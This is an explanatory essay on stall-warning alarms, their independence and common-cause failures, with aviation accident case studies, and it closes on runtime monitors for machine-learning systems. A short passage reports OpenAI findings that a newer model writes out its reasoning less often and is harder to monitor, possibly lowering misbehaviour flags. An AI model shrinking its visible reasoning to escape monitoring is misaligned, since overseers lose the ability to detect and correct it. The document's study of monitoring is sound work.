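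Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger increase in false alarms. Participants seem to have tolerated some false alarms. This is encouraging for stall horns, because any horn that starts early enough will sometimes sound when no stall is coming.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier experiments and looked separately at people who checked an alarm before responding. People were more likely to follow an alarm without checking when alarms were more often right, and more likely to accept silence without checking when silence was more reliable. They checked more when the system performed worse. This is sensible if checking is quick, but a pilot who stops to check in a steep turn near the ground may use up all the warning time.

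In Schuler's own experiments, people adjusted their behaviour as they learned from each trial whether the alarm had been right. Telling them in advance how often it was right made them adjust only slightly faster. Pilots rarely get feedback this clear. If a pilot lowers the nose when the horn sounds, the aircraft does not stall, and the pilot may never learn whether it was about to.

### How reliable an alarm has to be

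In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that an aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. In Dixon's experiment, the 60% alarm with many false alarms left people worse off, which fits this estimate, but the 60% alarm with many misses was not significantly worse than no alarm. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's ability to detect a signal. But they also cite recent studies in which people with an aid performed well short of the best possible result.

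The 70% figure is a poor guide for stall horns, though, because stalls are rare. In many of these experiments the signal is common, so an aid has to detect it often to be right most of the time. The invented horn is right in 99% of all turns, counting the silent ones, even though 91% of its alarms are false. A disconnected horn would be right in 99.9%, because 999 of every 1,000 turns are safe. A regulator would learn much more from how many stalls the horn detects and how often it sounds in safe flight.

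### Alarms that pilots do not hear

A pilot may fail to respond to an alarm because they didn't notice it, rather than because they disbelieved it. *Inattentional deafness* is the failure to notice a sound, despite normal hearing, because another task is taking up one's attention.

*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* gives three explanations for unanswered cockpit alarms. One is that frequent false alarms can make pilots distrust them. Another is that a harsh alarm can raise a pilot's stress so much that his first reaction is to silence the noise instead of working out what it means. Neither explains why some pilots seem not to have perceived the alarm.

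The remedy depends on why a pilot doesn't respond to the horn. Reducing false alarms should help a pilot who distrusts it, but would do much less for one who is too busy to hear it. An investigator usually can't tell the two apart by their behavior, because both carry on flying as before. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, which deals with air traffic controllers, cites research in which the P300, an electrical brain response to sound, was weaker when people failed to notice an alarm. Such brain recordings are useful for testing alarms in a laboratory, but are too noisy to use easily during real work.

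The evidence that a demanding visual task causes this deafness is mixed. *The unnoticed zoo*, a study of people listening to music, describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which an unexpected tone sounded while people did a visual task. When the task was easy, 21 of 28 people reported the tone, but only seven did when it was hard. Murphy and colleagues later did not find this effect in four experiments, but they used demanding listening tasks instead of visual ones, so their results do not directly contradict the first.

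The evidence is stronger for pilots. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* cites several simulator studies and one in real flight that link missed alarms to limited mental capacity. This is a reason to use a stick shaker as well as a horn, since a pilot concentrating on what he sees may still feel the control column shaking. The pilots who compared warnings in the Diamond DA42 also tended to miss spoken ones and generally found the shaker most effective.

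### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude in turbulence. The pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA, France's accident investigator, as saying that the captain returned about 90 seconds after the trouble began, when the aircraft had already stalled. It hit the Atlantic almost three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

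Both the shaking of the aircraft and the stall alarm warned the crew, and the alarm at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots mentioned neither. They had far more time and height than a Beaver pilot in a low turn, so a short warning does not explain this accident.

Investigators could not establish why the crew did not respond to the stall warning. AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports two of the BEA's suggestions. The pilots may have thought the shaking and air noise meant they were flying too fast, or they may have been too stressed and absorbed in their instruments to register the alarm. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that they may have thought the warnings were false. They had just lost their airspeed readings, so they had some reason to distrust the aircraft's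 other signals.

Mistaking the buffet for a sign of flying too fast was especially dangerous, because pilots respond to overspeed by slowing down or raising the nose, which makes a stall worse. The mistake was avoidable, since the BEA noted that buffet on the A330 occurs only on the approach to a stall, but the cue could help only a crew who knew that. The aircraft also had no direct display of angle of attack, which might have shown the pilots that the wing was far beyond its critical angle.

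The alarm itself had a serious fault. When the measured airspeed became very low, the aircraft's computers stopped treating the data as valid and the warning went silent, although the aircraft was still stalled. The BEA reported in 2011 that when the pilot pushed the nose down, a little over two minutes before the impact, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again and the stall warning restarted.

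Lowering the nose, the correct action, therefore turned the alarm on. A pilot who took silence to mean safety could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. Nobody knows whether this pilot thought so, but the silence was certainly misleading, because every valid angle-of-attack reading was above 35 degrees. *Flying* magazine reported that the BEA's final report called for a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds, along with better training and better information on the instruments.

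French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were to blame for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. A lower court acquitted both companies of manslaughter in 2023. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that an appeal court reversed this on 21 May 2026, finding them "solely and entirely responsible" and fining each 225,000 euros. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. The families' lawyers had argued that both companies knew about the problem with the airspeed tubes, but that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

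## What makes a warning channel independent

The stall alarm on Air France 447 was a separate device, but it still depended on a second measurement, airspeed, and went silent when that reading became very low.

An alarm that does not rely on the pilot noticing buffet can still share a sensor, a computer or a power supply with other systems, and it fails if the shared part fails.

| Part of the alarm | How it can lose its independence | Example |
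|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The same sensor feeds other displays or an automatic control | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 |
| Processing | One program produces all the warning signals | Pilatus PC-12 test flight |
| Power | The failure also cuts off the alarm's electricity | American 191, 1979 |
| Signal to the operator | The same sound has another meaning | Helios 522, 2005 |
| People | Pilots or mechanics disable the alarm or set it wrongly | Ketchikan, 1997 |

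Buffet needs no electricity or software, so it avoids several of these problems. But buffet and a stall alarm both depend on the wing, and damage to it can affect both.

### One broken engine mount on American 191

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 was taking off from Chicago O'Hare when its left engine broke away, along with the pylon that attached it and about three feet of the wing's front edge. The aircraft climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left until its wings were past vertical, and crashed 31 seconds after lift-off. All 271 people on board and two people on the ground died.

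The DC-10's slats were a bigger problem than the loss of one engine's thrust, which would not normally have made the plane uncontrollable. Slats are panels on the front edge of the wing that extend so that the plane can fly slowly, and only trapped hydraulic fluid held them out. The engine cut the fluid lines as it separated from the wing, and the airflow pushed the left wing's outer slats back in. According to the NTSB's *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979), this raised the left wing's stall speed to 159 knots. The pilots could not see the wing from the cockpit. They followed the airline's procedure for a failed engine, which called for a speed six knots lower, and the left wing stalled as they slowed.

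In flight tests, the DC-10's buffet met the required margin at every flap setting except landing, where it began only a few knots before the stall. The manufacturer therefore installed a stall warning system (NTSB, 1979). In the Chicago accident, the inner slats were still extended, so the air separated only from the outer part of the left wing and the turbulence missed the tail. The NTSB concluded that there was little or no buffet and that rough air could have hidden any that did occur.

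The alarm was a stick shaker with one motor, on the captain's control column. The left engine's generator powered the motor, so the alarm stopped working when the engine fell off. The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10* notes that American had not bought the optional second shaker for the first officer, who was flying.

Power for the shaker motor would not have been enough, though. The DC-10 had two stall warning computers, either of which could start the shaker, but each read only the slats on its own side. The right computer's sensors showed extended slats, so it would have used a stall speed that was too low for the damaged wing. Only the left computer could have given the correct warning, and it lost power with the generator.

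A working alarm might have given the pilots useful time. The rule at that time called for a warning 7% above the stall speed, or closer to it if the warning was clear enough. The damaged wing stalled at 159 knots, so a 7% margin would have put the warning at about 170 knots, a speed the aircraft passed some nine or ten seconds before it began to roll. In simulator tests with a working alarm, pilots flew the damaged aircraft successfully. Some recovered even after the roll had begun, but they knew about the accident in advance. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect the same of a crew without the alarm.

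FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* describes the changes that followed. A 1980 directive required two computers that each monitored the outer slats on both wings, and a shaker on each pilot's column that either computer could start. American Airlines changed its procedure so that a crew already flying faster than the normal engine-out climb speed would keep more of the extra speed, which increased the margin even if the alarm had failed.

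The original damage occurred during maintenance, when American's mechanics used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together to save time. The manufacturer's instructions called for removing them separately, and a small slip of the forklift could crack the rear mount. Continental Airlines used a similar method and damaged two mounts. According to the NTSB, the manufacturer helped repair one of them and described the damage in a report for DC-10 operators, but American did not recall receiving it. The FAA's inspector for Continental did not know about the cracks. Inspections after the crash found nine more cracked mounts on other DC-10s.

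If a mechanic adjusts the sensors of two alarms using the same wrong instructions, both can give the same wrong reading, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

### What a shared failure does to the odds

Before the Chicago crash, McDonnell Douglas had judged it very unlikely that a slat fault and an engine failure would occur together on the same side. That judgment is reasonable for unrelated failures, but in this crash the broken mount caused both. The NTSB thought the certification rules might have been inadequate because they did not require manufacturers to account for several malfunctions resulting from one failure.

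A common-cause failure is a single event that disables two safeguards engineers had counted as separate. Suppose two alarms each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 100 × 100, or 10,000, times.

Now suppose that 10% of each alarm's failures come from a shared cause. Let q be the chance that one alarm fails and β the share of its failures that also disable the other. Then, approximately:

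P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925 demands, and shared failures account for more than 90% of it.

Adding a third alarm hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two alarms fail together | Three alarms fail together |
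|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A third alarm makes a complete failure 100 times rarer if the alarms share no failures, but it makes almost no difference if 10% of failures are shared. In the second case, moving one of the first two alarms to a separate power supply could be a much better use of the money.

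Under Transport Canada's guidance for large aeroplanes, a stick pusher needed to make up for poor stall behaviour should fail to operate no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours. The pusher and the stall warning should fail together no more than about once in 10 million. If their failures were unrelated, a warning that failed once in 1,000 hours would meet the joint target. But if 10% of the pusher's failures also disable the warning, both will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times too often. Meeting the target would require fewer than one in 1,000 of the pusher's failures to disable the warning too, which is difficult if both devices use the same vanes.

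The 10% figure is only an illustration. Shared failures are rare, so a manufacturer seldom has enough of them to measure β accurately. Engineers also have to look for shared parts directly, for example by tracing each alarm's wiring back to its generator.

### One vane on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. As a result, a pilot did not have to pull as hard near the stall as certification rules required. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high.

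On the MAX, the MCAS software produced part of a natural cue, the growing pull on the column, using only one angle-of-attack vane at a time. The stick shaker also depended on the vanes, so a single bad vane could start the shaker and make MCAS push the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

This happened in the 2018 and 2019 crashes, which killed 346 people, according to WBJB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) confirms that one of the two vanes malfunctioned in each accident and that the bad readings set off the stick shaker.

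The vanes also supplied data for the airspeed and altitude displays. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020) quotes the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger as saying that the failed vane set off both the shaker, which meant the aircraft was too slow, and a loud clacker, which meant it was too fast. Pilots had to decide which warning to believe while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. Stumo, whose daughter died in the second crash, in Ethiopia, told the US Senate that the other vane on that aircraft had been working but was not connected to MCAS.

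Comparing the two vanes' readings would have revealed the fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert the pilots when the two disagreed, but a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Most airlines had not bought the display, so most aircraft had no working alert. Even a working alert could not have shown the pilots which vane was wrong.

The FAA's 2020 directive for returning the MAX to service required new software for the flight controls and displays, and a test of the angle-of-attack sensors on each aircraft. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree, so it no longer depends on a single sensor. A false stick shaker warning can still distract the crew.

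### The angle-of-attack changes due by 2029

In December 2022 the US Congress let Boeing seek approval for two new MAX models, the 737-7 and 737-10, without a modern crew alerting system. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that, in return, the law required a third source of angle-of-attack data across the MAX fleet and a switch to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

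The deadlines in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) depended on when the FAA approved the 737-10, which it did on 20 October 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, new MAX aircraft must have the enhancements from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026. Those without the enhancements can therefore keep flying for up to three more years, until more than a decade after the first crash.

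Boeing's new system runs five software checks on each vane's behavior. As the nose rises at take-off, for example, a vane should briefly swing to a high reading, and once the aircraft is flying fast enough, the reading should settle near zero. A bird strike can make a vane jump to a very high reading and cut the current that heats it. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see "AOA FAIL" and which side the faulty vane is on. Unlike a simple comparison, these checks can identify which of two vanes is wrong.

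Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for vane failures and concluded that the checks would have caught every one. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own analysis and covers only past failures. Boeing gives no figure for how often the checks might reject data from a healthy vane, an error that could remove a real stall warning.

The new switch lets pilots turn off the stick shaker if a bad reading gets past the checks. Canada had insisted on a way to do this before the MAX returned to service because constant noise and vibration make flying safely harder. The switch could also silence a real warning, so its safety depends partly on pilots using it only after identifying a fault.

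### Three false signals on the Pilatus PC-12

The Pilatus PC-12 is a single-engine turboprop with a stall horn, stick shaker and stick pusher. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0271* (2025) describes a test flight that included manoeuvres close to zero g (near-weightlessness). When the aircraft later came in to land with its flaps at 40 degrees, all three devices operated at a higher airspeed than expected.

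The shaker and horn shared the faulty software, so their agreement was very weak evidence that a stall was close, though a pilot might have taken it as proof. The false push was the most dangerous part, because it lowers the nose when the aircraft may have no height to spare. EASA warned of a heavier workload for the pilot and possibly reduced control. It did not explain in its directive why the earlier manoeuvres affected the landing.

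The directive, issued on 2 December 2025, gives owners of the affected aircraft 12 months from 16 December to install corrected software. It also requires new instructions for pilots. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pilatus Aircraft Ltd. Airplanes* (2026) proposed the same fix in March for 265 aircraft, at an estimated cost of $340 each. The FAA's final rule took effect on 14 July 2026.

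The low cost is typical of a software fault, but so is the number of aircraft affected. The FAA noted that delivered aircraft had the same software as the test aircraft. A second computer running the same program would not have helped, because both would probably have produced the same error.

Another PC-12 fault involved shared power. In January 2026 the FAA proposed a directive after the battery voltage fell during an engine start and the avionics shut down. The pilot needs the temperature display during a start because a turbine engine can overheat then. TBX's *AD 2026-15-07* (2026), a company blog post on the resulting directive, explains that the shutdown also disables the automatic protection that should stop an overheating start. The display and its backup therefore fail together while the engine start is putting a heavy load on the battery.

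### How often the alarm fails when the cue is missing

Manufacturers can measure how often an alarm fails overall, but an operator who also relies on a natural cue needs to know how often the alarm fails when that cue is missing.

Suppose buffet is absent in 10% of approaches to a stall and the alarm misses 4% of all approaches. If these failures are independent, the pilot gets neither warning in 0.10 × 0.04, or 0.4%, of approaches. But if ice or wing damage can affect both warnings, the alarm might miss 30% of the approaches without buffet. The pilot then gets neither warning in 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, of approaches, more than seven times as often.

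In the second case, the alarm can still miss 4% of approaches overall if it misses only about 1.1% of those with buffet. A third alarm might also miss 4% overall but never miss one when buffet is absent.

| Relation between alarm and buffet | Alarm misses when buffet is present | Alarm misses when buffet is absent | Neither gives a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Tend to fail together | 1.1% | 30% | 3% |
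| Never fail together | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |

An engineer who tested these alarms only in gentle stalls with clear buffet would rank them in the wrong order. The alarm that tends to fail together with buffet would look like the best of the three, catching 98.9% of the stalls, while the most useful one would look like the worst, catching 95.6%. Test pilots need to fly in conditions where buffet is weak or missing to find the right alarm, even though those conditions occur on a small share of flights.

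An alarm that measures something different from the existing one can catch a danger the other misses or detects late. After several loss-of-control accidents, the NTSB recommended low-airspeed alerts for commercial aircraft, with both a sound and a visual signal. In a 2010 Federal Register notice, the FAA asked an industry group to study such alerts. An airspeed alert can miss a stall in a hard turn at high speed, but an angle-of-attack alarm can catch it. In ice, a cautious airspeed alert may sound before an angle-of-attack alarm set for a wing without ice.

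An engineer has to check where a warning's data comes from. On the 737 MAX, a faulty angle-of-attack vane could make the displayed airspeed wrong, so an extra airspeed alert that used the same data would have provided less protection than its separate display suggested.

### Designing an alarm that fails separately

Two American rules for large aeroplanes cover much of what a designer would need to do. Section 25.1322, which the FAA revised in November 2010, deals with alerts to the crew, and section 25.1309 deals with the safety of aircraft systems in general. Although neither rule applies to a Beaver, they are useful for judging a proposed alarm.

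An alarm should have its own sensor, or at least a way to detect when a shared sensor is wrong. Neither rule requires this directly. Since 2024, section 25.1309 has required that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and that any catastrophic combination of failures be extremely improbable. The NTSB's report on American 191 gives the FAA's usual figure for "extremely improbable" as one chance in a billion.

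The rule is strong if engineers identify the whole chain of events. But losing a stall alarm is not catastrophic by itself, so an analysis that considers the alarm separately may accept an alarm with only one motor or one generator. The danger on the DC-10 became clear only when someone asked what else an engine would damage if it came off.

The signal should be hard to miss and have only one meaning. Section 25.1322 requires alerts that the crew can detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts occur together. Warnings must also reach at least two of the crew's senses, which a loud stick shaker can do because pilots feel and hear it. Using one horn for two dangers, as on Helios 522, makes an alert much harder to understand. The contradictory warnings on the 737 MAX were a different problem, because each signal was distinct but a bad vane could set off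 both warnings.

An alarm should also report its own faults, because otherwise silence may mean either that there is no danger or that the alarm has failed. Section 25.1309 requires that information about unsafe system conditions reach the crew in time for them to act. It also requires designers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to limit how long they last. The fault indicator needs its own power supply, since a light on the alarm's circuit won't come on if that circuit loses power.

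If an alarm cannot report its own faults, frequent tests limit how long a fault stays hidden. Suppose a horn breaks on average once in 1,000 flight hours. If a mechanic tests it every 100 hours, a fault goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the horn is dead for about 5% of flying time. If the pilot tests it before every one-hour flight, the figure falls to about 0.05%. This works only if the test covers the whole alarm, from the sensor to the sound, because a button that just sounds the horn will not reveal a jammed sensor.

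Pilots need a way to stop a false alarm, but they should not be able to disable the alarm without noticing. Section 25.1322 sensibly requires that the crew be able to silence an alerting system if it fails and its noise makes flying unsafe. Pilots must not be able to operate the control by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. The circuit breaker at Ketchikan would not have met this requirement, because pilots pulled it routinely.

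Transport Canada treats stick pushers differently from stall warnings. Pilots must always be able to disarm a pusher because a false push can put the aircraft into the ground. Transport Canada has also accepted pushers that do not operate below 400 feet, but it does not normally accept switching off the stall warning, except at low speed early in the take-off run. The reasoning is sensible, but with such a pusher, only the warning and the pilot can prevent a stall below 400 feet. The pusher would not have acted at Tadoussac, where the aircraft stalled at about 175 feet, or at Chicago.

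The alarm should also give few false warnings, because pilots respond more slowly to an alarm they distrust. Section 25.1322 requires designs that prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree before a warning sounds, but then a fault in either sensor can block a real warning. In the table below, each sensor misses one danger in 100 and gives a false signal in one safe flight in 1,000, and all failures are unrelated.

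| When the alarm sounds | Dangers missed | Safe flights with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor signals danger | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors does | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Both of two sensors do | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three sensors do | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 330,000 |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree greatly reduces both missed warnings and false alarms, which is why a third source of angle-of-attack data is attractive. Three identical vanes that ice up together would lose most of this benefit. A third source that calculates the angle from other measurements is less likely to fail at the same time as the vanes.

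Reducing false alarms is especially valuable during take-off, when the crew has almost no time to check them. NTSB's *Texas International Airlines, Inc., Douglas DC-9-14, N9104* (1977) describes a crew at Denver whose stick shaker started after they raised the nose to lift off. They abandoned the take-off with too little runway left to stop, and the aircraft ran off the end.

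## Warning of failure in AI-enabled systems

Engineers can build a stall horn because they know what to measure at the wing. They rarely have a comparable measurement for software built with machine learning, the method behind most current AI. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so engineers cannot list in advance every input on which it will fail.

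Aviation is starting to face this problem. According to EASA (2026), companies are exploring AI to assist pilots and air traffic controllers, predict maintenance needs and analyse safety data. One system under study draws a box around the runway in a camera image during landing, so that another program can calculate the aircraft's position. When the system fails, it may draw an equally neat box around the wrong patch of ground.

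### The natural cues and why they can be missing

Users of a learned system have a few natural cues that it may be failing. Its answers may be wrong more often or become erratic, as when an object detector's bounding box jumps between frames or disappears. Many models also attach a confidence score to each answer, and some language models write out their reasoning before answering.

Erratic output is the closest equivalent of buffet, but a steady mistake doesn't produce it. A detector that mistakes a straight road for the runway can mark the same road in every frame. Language models stay fluent when their facts are wrong. Other software can also hide the cue, much as the autopilot did on China Airlines 006. If a landing program averages the aircraft's position over several seconds, the pilot may see a smooth path while the detector's boxes jump.

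A confidence score can be a useful cue if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But engineers usually check calibration on data that resemble the training data. The scores may no longer match the accuracy after a distribution shift, when the data the model receives differ from the data it was built on.

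Suppose a detector's accuracy and average confidence are both 95% in clear weather. In haze, its accuracy might fall to 70% while its average confidence falls only to 92%. Someone watching the confidence scores would see little change, even though the detector was wrong six times as often.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a confidence threshold let many errors through. The researchers trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The detector reported a box only if its confidence was above 0.695, but about 13% of the boxes it reported were still wrong. Under the strict standard they used, a box counted as right only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

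Visible reasoning can reveal more than a score, because it may expose a mistake or a harmful plan before the model acts. But training shapes this text and can make it less informative. A 2025 paper co-written by researchers at the AI company OpenAI called visible reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) adds that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend. OpenAI treats monitoring as "an additional layer of protection" and wants auditing methods that examine more than the written reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal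 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but a monitor with less reasoning to check could also raise fewer flags.

### How long a fall in accuracy takes to show

Falling accuracy is the most direct cue, but it can take a long time to notice. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. Someone who checks a few answers a day will find an occasional error at either rate, so they have to count errors over many answers to tell the difference.

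The number of cases depends on how many false alarms and misses they will accept. Let p₀ be the old error rate and p₁ the new one. For a test that looks only for a rise in errors, the number of checked cases is approximately:

n = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10:

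n = (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300)² / 0.05² ≈ 150

Checking 150 cases at ten a day takes 15 days. The checker should expect seven or eight errors at the old accuracy and 15 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 12 or 13. They would still miss the drop in accuracy about one time in five.

| Change in accuracy | Checked cases needed | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | 20 to 30 | 2 to 3 days |
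| 95% to 90% | About 150 | 15 days |
| 95% to 93% | About 820 | Nearly 12 weeks |
| 99% to 98% | About 790 | Over 11 weeks |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | About 8,000 | More than 2 years |

The error rate doubles in both the second and last rows, but errors are so rare in the last row that the checker needs more than 50 times as many cases to be equally sure. Falling accuracy is therefore a particularly poor warning of failure in very reliable systems, which are also the ones people are least likely to check.

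Damage can build up during the wait. If the system that fell to 90% accuracy gives 1,000 answers a day, it produces about 1,500 wrong ones in 15 days, 750 more than before the drop. The wait is longer if the correct answers arrive late. For example, a mechanic may not be able to check a model's prediction of a crack until the next inspection. If that takes 60 days, the first 150 results will not be complete until about day 75.

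Checking the total every day and stopping as soon as it seems bad makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. Tests designed for repeated checking compensate by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

A failure that occurs only in certain conditions can take even longer to notice. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 60% in fog, and one case in 20 is foggy. Overall accuracy falls only to about 93%, so someone checking ten random cases a day would need more than three months to detect the change. If they checked only foggy cases, seven cases would be enough. But they would first have to suspect that fog was the problem, which is the difficulty Norman saw with alarms for autopilot failures.

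### When an update moves the errors

People who work with an AI system learn where it tends to fail, as pilots learn how an aircraft behaves near a stall. A software update can make that knowledge outdated even if it makes the system more accurate, much as a STOL kit can change a wing's stall warning.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI system affects the performance of a person working with it. People worked with the system for 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers replaced the 80% accurate version with one that was 85% accurate. The team did better when the new version was compatible with what people had learned about the old one's errors, but when the new version made errors in different cases, the team did worse than it would have done with the old version.

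In a hypothetical example, an AI system gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, all of type A. Its user has learned this, so he handles type A himself and gets 18 of the 20 right, which brings the team's total to 98. After an update, the AI gets every type A case right but fails on 15 cases of type B. The user still handles type A and trusts the AI with the rest, so the team now gets only 83 right, even though the AI alone would get 85, up from 80 before the update.

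In the experiment, performance stabilized again as people learned the new pattern of errors. Learning the pattern could take much longer in a job where errors are rare or people find out the right answer weeks later. A pilot might encounter a particular failure only once, and an updated system could fail in a situation where he has learned to trust it.

A developer can look for moved errors before release by running both versions on the same cases and calculating the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 65 out of 80, or 81%. Nearly a fifth of the answers the user had come to rely on are now wrong, even though overall accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

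Bansal and colleagues also tried to keep updates from introducing new errors by adding an extra penalty during training for mistakes the old version had not made. In simulations of three high-stakes uses, this made updates more compatible with the old version, but developers had to give up some of the gain in accuracy. That could be worthwhile for a team whose members have no time to retrain.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, since different people see different cases. In one set of results, choosing a method for each user improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, but the improvement varied widely, and some of the methods made the trade-off worse on average. The "users" were categories such as husbands and wives, so these results do not show how real people would respond to a personalised update.

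An update can also make a separate monitor fitted to the old version less reliable. The monitor may compare the model's internal values with those recorded during earlier training, and new training can change the values the model produces. Engineers then need to refit and retest the monitor, much as an installer has to readjust a stall horn after a change to the wing.

### Monitors that check the input and the model

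A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks an automated system while it operates and warns or intervenes. It can reject the first bad image because it doesn't have to wait for the correct answer.

Dario and colleagues built three monitors for their runway detector. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that its approach was within the range for which the engineers had designed the detector. In a real aircraft, these data would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. A check like this is comparatively easy to verify because it follows fixed rules.

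The second monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edge detail and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) before the image reached the detector. It rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images.

The third monitor checked the values in the detector's last internal layer after it had processed the image. The researchers had recorded the ranges of these values when the detector correctly detected runways in training. If a new image produced values outside those ranges, the monitor rejected the detector's answer.

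The detector was wrong on about 20% of the ordinary test images. The table shows this as 202 wrong and 798 right per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Detector's internal values | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

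Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct answers. Rejecting images at random would be right 20% of the time, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at detecting errors. Of the answers that all three monitors accepted, nearly 18% were wrong, compared with 20% without any monitor.

The position monitor is meant to enforce the design limits, so it is correct to reject an image from outside those limits even if the detector happens to get it right. The image monitor may have rejected so many ordinary images because the training set covered only 22 runways. More varied training images might reduce these false alarms.

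The researchers then degraded the test images in five ways, including fog and random noise, at three levels of severity. These changes did not affect the position data, so this test covered only the other two monitors. The next table compares four of the conditions.

| Images | Detector wrong | Errors caught by image monitor | Errors caught by internal monitor | Right answers rejected by image monitor |
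|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 27% | 94% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% | 22% |

The image monitor caught every error in heavy noise by rejecting every image. This is reasonable when the detector is nearly always wrong, but less so in heavy fog, where the detector was right on 71% of the images and the monitor rejected almost all of them. The researchers considered such rejection rates acceptable because these conditions are rare, but fog is also when pilots would most want help finding the runway.

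In medium frosted blur, the image monitor rejected a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. A pilot using it to decide which images to trust would have been slightly safer ignoring it. The internal monitor missed 94% of the errors in heavy noise, where the detector performed worst, perhaps because the noise also disrupted the internal values the monitor relied on. Like buffet, its warning came from the part that was failing, so this kind of monitor needs a second one that examines the input separately.

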